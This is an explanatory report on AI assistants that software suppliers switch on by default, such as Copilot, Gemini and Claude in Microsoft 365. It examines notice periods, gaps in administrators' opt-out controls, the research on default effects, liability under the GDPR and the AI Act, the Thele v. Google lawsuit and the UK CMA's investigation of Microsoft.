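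Administrators can also receive notice of a change before they get the control to opt out of it. Microsoft said that its new switch for Anthropic's models would appear on 8 December 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) reports that the switch had not reached its author's tenant four days later. The delay did no harm there because the models were off by default in that tenant's region. Elsewhere, a late switch would have left administrators less time to opt out.

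Whether two or four weeks is enough depends on how much the customer has to review. The consultant estimated that adding Anthropic to an existing impact assessment takes half a day to a day, which fits within any of these windows. A first assessment of a whole assistant can take far longer. SURF and Microsoft took about nine months to get from the first Dutch assessment of Copilot to the revised one, and spent much of that time negotiating and making changes. Every notice window in the table is much shorter than that, although an organisation would normally do this work before buying the product. Most of these changes fall between the two cases, because they involve a new company or a new location for data but not a whole new product.

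Internal procedure can use up the available time before anyone studies the change. In the organisations that Microsoft's guide describes as capable, IT staff meet weekly to sort new announcements and send selected ones to a change review board. If the board meets every four weeks, a notice may wait up to seven days for the staff meeting and another 28 for the board meeting, a total of 35 days, which is longer than any window in the table. If the board meets every fortnight, the longest wait is 21 days. The organisation would then have a week to spare under GitHub's windows but would miss the OpenAI deadline by six days.

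Administrators can get around this simply by turning a new feature off first and reviewing it later. Turning it off takes minutes, and they can turn it on again once the board has met. Convective gives similar advice to GitHub customers that have no procedure for reviewing new AI features. This works well, but customers have to recreate opt-in manually by responding to each notice.

Microsoft's deferred release delays some features by 30 days, but not all of them. According to AdminDroid, administrators should check each announcement for a "Deferred-capable" flag, because a feature without it arrives on the normal date even if the customer has chosen deferred release.

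Under its data protection contract, Microsoft committed to at least six months' notice of any new subprocessor that would handle customer data. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that a revision on 22 May reduced this to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions. In exchange, Microsoft must let customers disable such a subprocessor until at least six months after the notice. PPC Land quotes the lawyer Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, who thinks the change reflects how fast AI suppliers now come and go. He concludes that a customer's review process "cannot still operate like an annual vendor refresh". PPC Land considers 30 days tight for a full impact assessment when legal, purchasing, IT and product staff all have a say.

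Seven weeks after that revision, Microsoft announced that it would switch on OpenAI's models in 15 days. That appears to be less notice than the contract requires, but Microsoft could have given the required notice earlier through its formal list of subprocessors.

The six-month clause matters more in the long run, because it guarantees the off switch only for a limited time. If the notice of 9 July was the formal one, the guarantee for OpenAI ends on 9 January 2027. Microsoft may well keep the switch for longer, as it has kept the one for Anthropic for almost a year. A customer that objects to a new subprocessor can cancel without penalty during the notice period, but if the product is part of a suite, the customer has to cancel the whole suite. Hardly any organisation would give up its email over one AI supplier. Microsoft (2026) issued a further edition of the contract in November, so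 it is worth checking the current wording before relying on these terms.

### Claude in Europe

If a European customer made no decision about Claude in 2026, Claude could still go from switched off to switched on across Copilot within the year.

In January Microsoft turned Anthropic's models on for most commercial tenants outside the EU, the EFTA states and the United Kingdom, and left them off in those regions. Some customers there had already opted in under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft reset their switch to off and told them to opt in again under the new contract. Office 365 for IT Pros found this reasonable because the terms had changed.

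The position became less clear in April, when Microsoft issued a notice introducing a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) dates the notice to 3 April, and itelio's piece of the same title reproduces the details. The new setting would be on by default from 4 May for customers who had not turned on the general Anthropic setting, and the processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary.

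schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU* understood the change differently, as one that applied only after an administrator had enabled Anthropic in general. The wording of the notice is against that reading. So is a detail in the documentation, where Microsoft says that the narrower setting becomes unavailable once the general one is on. But the same page also warns that customers lose access to Anthropic's models if they have not enabled the company as a subprocessor, so the confusion is easy to understand. Microsoft added to it with another notice, for a rollout in mid-May, in which Microsoft said that Claude for editing Word documents would be off by default in the same regions.

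When Lamanna announced on 5 November that Claude would move inside the boundary, he described the setting as "disabled by default in the EU and EFTA" and said that organisations could turn the models on at any time. He gave no indication that Microsoft would soon turn them on itself. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would enable the models on 9 December in every EU and EFTA tenant that had not recorded a choice. An administrator who had reasonably concluded from Lamanna's post that no action was needed had 25 days to learn of the change before it took effect.

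A fair argument for the new default is that Microsoft had kept the models off because they were outside the boundary, and that reason is disappearing. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), the move removes an important compliance concern for many organisations. But a hospital that does not want another company handling patient data has the same reason to refuse wherever the computers are. A hospital that does care about location should check that its own processing has moved by 9 December, because Microsoft has said only that the move starts early in the month, and Lamanna's deadline is the end of the year.

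The argument does not work for the United Kingdom. Microsoft plans to switch Claude on there on the same day, again for customers with no recorded choice, but *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic processes their data in the United States. The UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, so the move does not change where British customers' requests go. A company with offices in Dublin and Belfast, each with its own tenant, could get the same default on the same day, with Dublin's requests processed inside the boundary and Belfast's in the United States. British administrators who see only the headlines about the EU may assume that their data is staying in Europe.

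### What an empty setting means at GitHub

GitHub has treated inaction by administrators in opposite ways within a year. In November 2025 it corrected an error that had let organisations turn on Copilot policies their parent enterprise had never configured. From then on, any policy the enterprise left unconfigured was disabled for its organisations. GitHub said this kept policies restricted "unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". The one exception was for policies that organisations had already enabled because of the error, which GitHub left on to avoid disruption. Under this rule, an enterprise administrator who wanted a policy off could safely leave it unconfigured.

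Eight months later, GitHub announced that unconfigured models would follow a new general policy, which was enabled by default. In September it announced a similar change for features. The earlier rule concerned how a policy passes from an enterprise to its organisations, while the new one concerns whether something new starts on or off, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. But an administrator who had learned in November that a blank setting meant no would have been wrong to rely on that the following August.

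Convective lists code review and the policy on MCP servers among the items the October change covers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an assistant to outside tools and data, and Convective says it would never leave this policy to a default. A company might have left the policy unset for a year because nobody was ready to decide, but from 22 October GitHub planned to treat an unset policy as enabled.

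Selecting "Let organizations decide" may not keep the feature off. Convective explains that when an enterprise administrator chooses this option, any settings an organisation hasn't configured follow the default. The administrator therefore has to tell every organisation owner about the change, or the feature will start in the teams that pay least attention to their settings.

Even so, GitHub's controls are better designed than most. An administrator can turn off the general model policy once, and later models stay off. GitHub lets customers do this for the whole enterprise or only for organisations with stricter requirements. Its settings page also shows whether somebody has explicitly enabled or disabled a model or whether it is following the default. That solves the problem SharePoint administrators had with "NoSites", where nobody could tell whether a colleague or Microsoft had chosen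 the setting.

GitHub began enforcing the model policy at different times for different enterprises, in a rollout that lasted until 1 September. An administrator who saw no new models on 26 August therefore could not conclude that the opt-out had worked.

### Gaps in the controls

Administrators may have to do more than switch a feature off to refuse it. Microsoft Fabric customers buy blocks of computing capacity, and one setting lets them reserve some of it for Copilot. *MC1217152 Tenant setting update* (2026) announced that Microsoft would turn this setting on for all tenants from 12 February. Administrators who already had it off and wanted to keep it off had to turn it on and then immediately off again. Microsoft took this as a sign that the organisation planned to enable the feature later, and left the setting off.

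The stakes were low because the change did not affect any capacity a customer was already using. Still, few people would guess that they had to accept a feature before they could decline it. An administrator who checked the setting in January, saw that it was off and closed the page would have found it on in February. A plain on-off switch causes this problem because it cannot record a refusal when it is already off. Microsoft avoided the problem with the OpenAI setting, which was off at first but let administrators refuse explicitly by selecting "No users".

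Selecting "No users" stops Copilot from sending requests to computers that OpenAI operates, but Copilot still uses the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure. This suits an organisation worried about which companies handle its data, but an administrator who thought they had refused OpenAI's models may be surprised to see GPT-5.6 still there. Microsoft also warns that some Copilot features may stop working, so opting out can remove more than the models themselves.

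Turning off Google's Gemini in Drive and Docs does not stop Gemini in Gmail from accessing a user's spreadsheets. To prevent that, the administrator has to turn Gemini off in the other apps too. Google offers these app-by-app controls only in certain editions, mostly the more expensive business and education ones. It lists at least seven further controls, for features such as the separate Gemini app, the research tool NotebookLM and automatic meeting notes. An organisation that wants no AI in Google Workspace therefore has to work through all of these settings, and check for new ones whenever Google adds a product.

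In SharePoint, administrators can exclude sites from Copilot, but the list holds at most 100. A university with 300 sites full of personnel and student records would have to protect the other 200 in some other way. One option is Restricted Content Discovery, but according to Topedia Blog, this also removes a site from organisation-wide search, so staff can find its documents only by searching within the site. That may be an advantage for disciplinary cases, but it would be a nuisance for staff policies, and the university might reasonably decide that keeping Copilot away from those was not worth it.

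Flex routing has one control in the Microsoft 365 admin centre and another in the admin centre for Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business apps. The second control follows the first unless the second is stricter, so turning flex routing off in the Microsoft 365 centre turns it off in both. schneider.im warns that an organisation may review only one of them. Overlapping controls should work this way, because an administrator who misses the second switch still gets the more cautious result.

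### Whether a refusal lasts

Explicit refusals have mostly held. GitHub promises never to change a model setting that an administrator has deliberately chosen, and Topedia Blog reports that Microsoft will respect an explicit refusal of Claude on 9 December. Both companies deserve credit for this, because customers can depend on a recorded decision, even if it matches the current default. Neither company's default includes Anthropic's models that require data retention.

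Partial permissions have proved less durable. Some European customers have allowed Claude only in Microsoft 365 apps such as Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft is retiring that option on 9 December, and erik365.blog reports that it will move these customers to "All users", the broadest permission, unless they choose something else first. Claude will then be available across Copilot, including in Copilot Studio, where staff build their own agents. Some of these customers probably have the narrower setting only because it was on by default from May. Others will have chosen it as a compromise, perhaps after consulting their works council or data protection officer.

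When a supplier removes an option, it has to decide what happens to the customers who were using it. Microsoft could have moved these customers to "No users", which would have taken a tool away from their staff, or asked them and waited for an answer. Both approaches had drawbacks, but Microsoft had shown in January that it was willing to interrupt people's work when terms changed, by resetting European customers who had said yes. Treating a wider permission the same way would have been consistent.

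SharePoint is the worst case, because Microsoft planned to override explicit refusals there after 1 November, including those that administrators had recorded on Asböck's advice. Following that advice had gained them less than five months. Asböck had also told readers not to trust the rollout and to set a reminder to check the setting in June. That now looks like sound advice for every default an organisation cares about, but an opt-out is weak if customers have to keep checking that it still applies.

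### Research on default effects

Defaults would matter much less if administrators readily changed settings that did not suit them. Research on other kinds of decision suggests that people often keep the default. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies, with 73,675 participants in total, on subjects such as organ donation, green energy and consumer purchases. On average, making an option the default increased how often people ended up with it by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when they had to opt in, an effect of that size would mean about 75% would have it when they had to opt out.

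The effect varied a good deal between studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three ways a default can work. People may avoid the effort of changing it, take it as a recommendation, or see it as something they already have and would lose by changing it. Defaults had larger effects when they worked in the second or third way.

The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed more than 200 publications on nudges, a broader group of techniques that includes defaults. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04, which would raise a rate of 50% only to about 52%.

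That result is an average over widely differing techniques, including reminders and redesigned labels, so it does not show that defaults have no effect. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for techniques that change how a choice is structured, which include defaults. It is reasonable to expect that defaults do influence people, but by less than 0.68 on average and by an amount that depends heavily on the setting.

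Neither analysis provides much evidence about professional administrators, since the studies mostly concern people choosing for themselves. An administrator is paid to manage settings, can ask a lawyer, and may have to justify those settings to an auditor. An administrator is therefore probably less inclined to take a supplier's default as good advice, particularly when the supplier earns more if the feature stays on.

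Effort may matter more for administrators, however. Changing one setting is easy, but deciding whether to change it can take days, and the next notice arrives within the week. The sense of loss could also be stronger. If a European tenant has never had Claude switched on in any app, an administrator who refuses it before 9 December takes nothing away from anyone. A month later, refusing it may mean removing a tool that the sales team has started to depend on, and explaining why. This is a good reason to decide during the notice window, even though administrators can still switch it off afterwards.

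The largest difference is that people in an experiment normally know they have a choice. An administrator who never saw the notice made no decision for the default to influence. The supplier's setting takes effect anyway, and would do so even if defaults had no effect on people's choices. One supplier makes more than 1,400 announcements a year, so missed notices may well be the more common reason for defaults to stand.

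GitHub and Microsoft could measure this from their own records, which show how many tenants recorded a choice before each deadline, how many turned the feature off afterwards, and whether small customers did so less often than large ones. They would learn more by asking a random sample of the customers who recorded no choice to choose explicitly. If nearly all of them kept the feature, silence would be a fair sign that customers wanted it, but if a third turned it off, the default would have left it on for many who did not.

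## Who is responsible when a default-on feature causes harm

A software supplier tells a hypothetical Dutch logistics company with 300 staff that an assistant with access to company files will be switched on by default in 30 days. The company's only administrator misses the notice. Two weeks after the assistant starts, a team leader asks it who can work nights in March. It answers that one warehouse worker can't, because he has epilepsy. It found this in a doctor's report that somebody had saved in a folder open to all staff.

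Under EU law, most of the responsibility falls on the employer, even though nobody there chose the assistant. The supplier's share depends largely on whether the employer's silence counted as an instruction.

### Whether silence is an instruction

Under the GDPR, the company is the controller of its personnel files. The supplier is a processor, so it may handle them only on the company's documented instructions.

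The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains these roles in its *Guidelines 07/2020*, finalised in July 2021. A processor may offer a ready-made service, but the controller has to "actively approve" the essential parts of the processing "and/or" be able to request changes to them. The essential parts are which data the processor handles, whose data they are, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A processor has more freedom over technical details, such as which software to use, so a supplier could probably replace one language model on its own servers with another without asking the controller. GitHub's longer retention of chats is different because it changes how long the data are kept.

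The controller can give an instruction in any written form, as long as it is recorded. If an administrator selects "on", the system can record that choice, but a setting that nobody has configured is not a record of any decision. The EDPB also expects a processor to notify the controller directly of changes to its standard data processing terms and get the controller's approval. Publishing the new terms on a website is not enough.

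The supplier has three possible answers. One is that the customer's signed contract for a constantly changing service is the documented instruction. Much would depend on the wording. The EDPB wants contracts to describe the data in detail and to specify any sensitive types, such as health records. A customer could hardly tell from a general right to add features that software will search its medical reports.

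The supplier's best argument relies on the words "and/or" in the guidelines. If being able to request changes is enough, an off switch might satisfy the guidelines without anyone's active approval. This argument is weaker when the person who could use the switch did not know about the feature.

The supplier could also argue that the team leader gave the instruction by typing the question. Employees act as part of the controller when they handle data under its authority. But by asking about night shifts, the team leader did not decide to let an assistant search medical reports, and a team leader would rarely have the authority to make that decision.

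Silence alone is therefore probably not an instruction to start using personal data in an essentially new way, though it might be if it follows a direct notice under a contract that clearly describes such changes. The company's position also gets weaker with time. If it discovers the assistant in March and leaves it on until June, it can hardly say in June that it never agreed. According to the EDPB, a controller that freely accepts a supplier's terms and uses the service takes on full responsibility for complying with the GDPR, even if it is much smaller than the supplier.

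### When the supplier becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself the purposes and means of processing breaks the regulation and counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing company that receives a client's customer database to advertise the client's products, and also uses it to develop its own business. The company becomes a controller for the second use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

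In the warehouse case, the assistant searched the files to answer a question about the company's own shifts, so the supplier would probably still be a processor, though perhaps one that had acted without instructions. If the supplier also used the doctor's report to improve its products, it would have a purpose of its own and might be a controller for that use. Atlassian's default-on data contribution raises this question more directly than an assistant that only answers prompts.

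### Objecting to a new subprocessor

The GDPR is clearer about what a customer's silence means when a supplier brings in another company. Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it passes personal data to a subprocessor. If the controller authorises each subprocessor specifically, the EDPB treats an unanswered request as refused. If the controller gives general authorisation in the contract, the processor must announce each new subprocessor and can treat a failure to object in time as consent.

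General authorisation suits a supplier with thousands of customers, since one customer's slow reply cannot hold up everyone else. The supplier must still actively tell customers about each new subprocessor, not just update a list they can look up. Customers also need to know where the subprocessor is, what it will do and what safeguards it has, and they must have a reasonable time to object, given the kind of processing involved. Microsoft's notice about OpenAI did more than update a list, but if it was the only notice, 15 days looks short for a company that may handle requests containing health data.

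An objection doesn't necessarily stop the change. The EDPB recommends that the contract set out what happens next, including a deadline for deciding whether to end the processing.

Consent to a subprocessor is also limited in scope. If the logistics company did not object to OpenAI, it may have agreed to let OpenAI process requests the company already sends. That would not by itself authorise the supplier to start searching personnel files.

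### Who assesses the risk and who reports the leak

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. An assistant that can search all of a company's files, including medical reports, may well need one. The employer, as the controller, must begin the assessment and remains accountable for it, even if the supplier does the work. The EDPB says the supplier must help "where necessary and upon request".

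This arrangement works badly when nobody at the company knows about a feature. The assessment has to come first, but the employer has no reason to start one or to ask the supplier for help. An employer that misses the notice still has the duty to do an assessment, so it has probably failed in that duty as well as left the folder open.

After the leak, the employer must decide whether it has to report what happened. Disclosing data to somebody inside the company can still be a personal data breach if that person had no authority to see it. Being able to open the folder does not settle whether they had that authority, because nobody had decided that team leaders should read medical reports. Under Article 33, the employer has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the privacy regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the worker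 too if the risk to him is high. Someone who assigns his shifts now knows about a diagnosis that could affect his job, which is a strong reason to notify both the regulator and the worker.

The supplier must tell the employer without undue delay when it discovers a breach in its own systems or a subprocessor's. In this case the supplier may have no such breach to discover, because the assistant stayed within the permissions and worked as designed. The employer will learn of the leak only if the team leader or the worker reports it.

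When the cause is a bug, like the one that let Copilot summarise confidential emails, the supplier finds out first, and the customer needs its help to work out whose data the bug affected. A contract can let the supplier notify the regulator directly, but the EDPB says the controller remains legally responsible for the notification.

### Who pays

The worker can claim compensation from the employer, the supplier or both under Article 82 of the GDPR. A controller is liable for damage caused by unlawful processing. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The supplier may therefore owe the worker nothing if the company's silence counted as an instruction.

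The worker must also show that he suffered damage, which can include distress. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a GDPR breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

When both are responsible, the worker can collect the full amount from either, and whoever pays can recover the other's share. Suppose a court awards him €6,000. It holds the employer two-thirds responsible for leaving the folder open and the supplier one-third responsible for starting the search without an instruction. The worker can collect the full €6,000 from his employer, which can then seek €2,000 from the supplier.

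The likely result changes with the cause of the leak.

| Cause of the leak | Who probably answers to the worker | What the employer might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Open folder, after an administrator chose "on" | Employer | Little or nothing |
| Open folder, with no recorded choice | Employer, and possibly the supplier | A share, if the supplier had no instruction |
| A supplier's bug bypasses a working restriction | Supplier, and possibly the employer | Much of the loss, subject to the contract |
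| A subprocessor fails to protect the data | Subprocessor or supplier, and possibly the employer | Its loss from the supplier, which answers for the subprocessor |
| The supplier uses the report for its own purposes | Supplier, as a controller | Most of the loss |

The team leader could be liable too. An employee who obtains data without authority and uses it for their own purposes becomes a controller for that use. The EDPB adds that the employer may still be partly responsible if poor security made this possible.

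### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the worker no separate right to compensation, but it places duties on both companies. The supplier is a provider because it puts an AI system on the market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based, as shown in a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal use outside work. 9am.works, a site for freelancers, takes this to include anyone who drafts a client proposal with an AI assistant.

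The logistics company can probably become a deployer of a feature it never chose, because the definition depends on use. Having the assistant available in the company's account hardly counts as use, but once the team leader asks it about shifts, an employee is using it at work, in an account that the company controls. The company also had the power to switch the assistant off. A lawyer could argue that nobody exercises authority over a system they don't know about, but under that reading employers would benefit from ignoring notices.

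A company that becomes the deployer of an ordinary office assistant currently takes on only light duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened the main one. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use these systems sensibly. They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Even this is difficult for a company that doesn't know its staff have an assistant.

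The July amendments postponed the heavier duties, which apply to high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include recruitment and some ways of managing workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Providers whose systems were already generating text, images, audio or video before 2 August had until this week, 2 December 2026, to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated output, but that rule would not have kept the worker's diagnosis private.

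A general assistant might become high-risk through the way a company uses it, but not by finding a medical report. If the team leader begins using it to assign shifts according to workers' personal characteristics, the company could become its provider for that high-risk use and take on many more duties. The amended Article 25 then requires the original supplier to share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. Such a statement in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the company with a provider's duties but no right to this information.

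The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

### What the contracts promise

Contracts determine how the two companies share a loss. In its Cloud Data Processing Addendum, Google promises business customers that it will process their data only on their instructions. It also promises not to train generative models on the data without permission. Because the Gemini app is on by default, whether Google keeps the first promise depends on what counts as an instruction.

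Google's promises also vary between products that look alike to staff. Apps from other companies that a user connects to Gemini have their own terms. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, makes a new copy of a file uploaded from Drive, and the organisation's file-sharing and data-region settings don't apply to the copy. Google's agreement for customers bound by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't cover Gemini Notebook or Gemini in Chrome. A hospital could therefore have the agreement for Gemini in Gmail but no cover when a nurse puts a patient's record into Gemini Notebook.

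When Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, it also extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to Claude in Copilot. Subject to conditions, Microsoft defends customers against copyright claims over what its AI products generate. The commitment shows that a supplier can take on a legal risk from AI when it wants customers to feel safe using a product, though it would not cover a leaked diagnosis.

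Bringing Anthropic under Microsoft's contract probably helped customers by making Microsoft answerable for Anthropic's handling of their data. When Anthropic's own terms applied, a customer whose data Anthropic mishandled would have had to seek redress from Anthropic first. Article 28(4) of the GDPR makes the original processor, here Microsoft, fully liable to the controller for a subprocessor's failures.

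Neither Google's privacy hub nor Microsoft's page on Anthropic's models sets a maximum for compensation. Customers need to check their main agreement, because business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the logistics company pays €30 a month for each of its 300 staff, or €108,000 a year, and a serious leak costs it €400,000 in investigations, legal advice and compensation. With a cap of one year's fees, it would bear at least €292,000 even if the supplier were entirely at fault. Some contracts set a higher cap for data protection failures, which is worth asking for. The cap does not reduce the worker's claim, because he never signed the contract.

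### Thele v. Google

In *Thele v. Google*, the best-known lawsuit over a default-on assistant, two US consumers accuse Google of switching Gemini on for Gmail, Chat and Meet without their consent. They filed the suit on 11 November 2025. ClassAction.org's *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI* reports their claim that Google made the change on or about 10 October 2025. They say that users previously had to opt in, and that after the change Gemini tracked private communications unless users found the setting and turned it off. They rely mainly on the federal Stored Communications Act and two California laws, one on invasion of privacy and one on unauthorised access to computer data.

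Google denies wrongdoing. Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC* reports that Google asked the court in January to dismiss the case, arguing that the users had not alleged that Gemini accessed their data or that they were harmed.

On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise agreed and dismissed the complaint. She wrote that the users "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). They had described what Gemini could read but had not identified anything it did read. She also held that they could not ask for an order against Google, because they could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. Vivian Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in class actions, expects the decision to matter as more privacy claims over AI reach the courts.

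Judge Wise ruled only that these users had not shown an injury that a federal court could address, and she gave them 21 days to amend their complaint. She did not decide whether switching Gemini on by default was lawful. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that the users had filed an amended complaint accusing Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in. The July decision is the latest reported ruling.

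Under the decision, a user who objects to a default has to show what the assistant did with their data, which is hard because much of that happens on the supplier's computers. This is easier for business customers, because Google gives administrators audit logs of how staff interact with Gemini. The warehouse worker would not have this difficulty, since a colleague read his diagnosis on a screen.

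Business accounts differ in other ways. The employer has the contract with Google and can sue for breach, whereas an employee usually has no contract with Google for the work account. An administrator also controls the main settings, so a court could less easily tell an employee to remove the risk by turning the feature off. This point would be weaker if the feature in dispute is covered by the settings Google lets employees change themselves.

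A new lawsuit may test who is responsible when an institution manages the accounts. On 1 December, lawyers for students and parents sued Google in Texas, asking the court to make it disable AI features in its education products, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations bringing the case. Focal News' *Berkeley Parent Joins Federal Lawsuit Seeking to Remove Google's Gemini AI* (2026) reports that eight families are suing, that they accuse Google of activating Gemini across school accounts without notice, and that they would accept an opt-out for parents instead. If parents cannot turn the features off, the court cannot dismiss their request on the ground that they could have done so, though Google might reply that the schools' administrators could.

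### Whether control should carry responsibility

The law mostly holds the employer responsible, but the employer did not decide to start the assistant. The supplier chose the default, the date and the length of notice, and could have seen from its records that this customer had made no choice. It could have waited for one with little loss to itself. On this argument, whoever controls a default should be responsible for the consequences when nobody else has made a choice.

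European lawmakers have linked some of a provider's duties to its control over an AI system. Their ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent took effect on 2 December. The European Union explains that a provider "retaining effective control" of its system, for instance through a web interface, may need ways to follow up and report misuse. An organisation that uses such a system for lawful purposes does not break the ban just because the provider failed to build proper safeguards. The ban concerns a far worse harm than an overshared file, but a supplier of cloud software keeps the same kind of control over its assistant.

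One argument against holding suppliers responsible is that only the customer knows its own data. The EDPB accepts that the controller often understands the risks better because it knows the circumstances. Making suppliers pay for leaks could also raise prices for careful customers, who would in effect be insuring companies that never check their permissions.

The two sides had already argued about this in the EDPB's 2020 consultation on its guidelines. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, stressed the role of contracts and standard terms in allocating responsibility and wanted flexibility over changes of subprocessor. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked for more clarity about how much technology providers influence the purposes and means of processing, "especially when there is a clear power imbalance". Under the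 final guidelines, a customer with less power than its provider still has its full duties, but the provider must notify it directly of changed terms and get its approval.

The reply is convincing about the folder, because the company created that danger and could have restricted access at any time. It is much less so about the decision to switch the assistant on, which the supplier made for a company whose data it knew it did not understand. A fair division would make the company pay for harm caused by poor permissions, and the supplier pay a share of any harm the assistant causes before the company has recorded a choice.

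Under this rule, customers would gain little by never answering, since they would still bear their own share of the loss and have to deal with the leak. The supplier would have a financial reason to get an answer from every customer, which it lacks when silence is enough. Suppliers could adopt the rule without a change in the law by promising in their contracts to cover part of such losses, much as Microsoft already does for copyright claims.

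## How regulators and public bodies have responded

Regulators can have a default changed before it does harm, whereas courts award compensation afterwards. Each regulator can act only on the wrongs its law covers. A competition authority asks whether a default keeps customers from choosing a rival product, and a consumer authority asks whether it led households to pay for something they did not want. Data protection authorities can stop an unjustified use of personal data. Some governments and parliaments, which are also customers, have turned off AI features on their own systems.

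The official action that most closely concerns workplace defaults is a British competition investigation into Microsoft. It could lead to rules on how Microsoft presents Copilot to businesses, but probably not before late 2027.

### Microsoft's market power in the UK

On 16 October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. A 2024 Act created this status, which lets the CMA write rules for a single company. To qualify, a company must have a high enough turnover, substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK, and a position of strategic significance. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power, so in this case it has to predict how AI will affect office software.

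The CMA had opened the case in May with an invitation to comment, *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). In it, the CMA estimated that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's products for work. The investigation covers the office suite, Windows for PCs and servers, databases, security software, and Copilot features in programs such as Outlook and Word. It excludes household customers.

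The CMA asked for evidence on four issues, including whether defaults and "pre-enabled functionality" steer people towards Microsoft's products. A default can do this even when customers are free to install something else, because the built-in tool is already in the programs they use and the alternative takes extra steps. The CMA added that, particularly with AI, some features learn from use and become more valuable the longer people keep them, so an early start for Copilot could make it harder for an equally good rival to catch up. It stressed that it had not yet formed a view on whether any of this called for intervention.

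In October the CMA said it would look further into AI if it designated Microsoft. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the AI tools that suit them best, and whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

Microsoft (2026) told the CMA in June that "Copilot deployment is an admin-controlled and optional paid add-on". That statement fairly describes the premium licence but not everything Microsoft calls Copilot. Later that month, Microsoft resumed automatically installing the Copilot app on computers whose administrators had not opted out.

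Microsoft argues more broadly in its defence that AI has made competition stronger. It cites ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and argues that software companies now have to add AI to the products their customers already use to remain competitive. It also says that small firms and public bodies with few resources may reasonably prefer one supplier for everything.

ChatGPT's popularity shows that people have alternatives, but an employee can use ChatGPT in a browser without giving it access to the company's mailboxes. Competition depends more on whether another company's assistant can work with Outlook and SharePoint as well as Copilot does. Microsoft says rivals can use the same connections to its software that it uses itself. If the CMA finds this is true, competitors will find it easier to overcome Copilot's default, since an administrator could replace Copilot with an equally capable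 tool. If rivals get only partial access, Copilot has an advantage that customers can't remove by changing a setting, and the default reinforces it.

The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), Microsoft opposed designation and Google supported it. Google sells a competing suite, so its support is unsurprising. It also switches Gemini on by default in that suite, but a rule written for Microsoft would not apply to Google. A British organisation could therefore get an explicit choice about Copilot but not about Gemini.

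### When the CMA could change a default

The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation alone would not change any setting. To change one, the CMA would have to draft a conduct requirement, consider whether it would be effective and proportionate, and consult the public. It can start this work during the investigation, and it does not have to prove that a practice has already caused harm. It may give a formal rule lower priority if voluntary commitments from Microsoft would help customers sooner.

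The CMA's regulation of Google search gives some idea of how quickly it might act on Microsoft. It gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025 and imposed the first three conduct requirements about eight months later, in June 2026. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* adds that the regulator did not begin consulting on updated proposals for a further requirement, on user choice, until September. At the same pace, the first rules for Microsoft would arrive in about October 2027, and a rule on defaults might take longer. Many more defaults will probably have taken effect by then, as Microsoft told the CMA that it had released more than 1,100 new features in the past year across Microsoft 365, Copilot, SharePoint and its security products.

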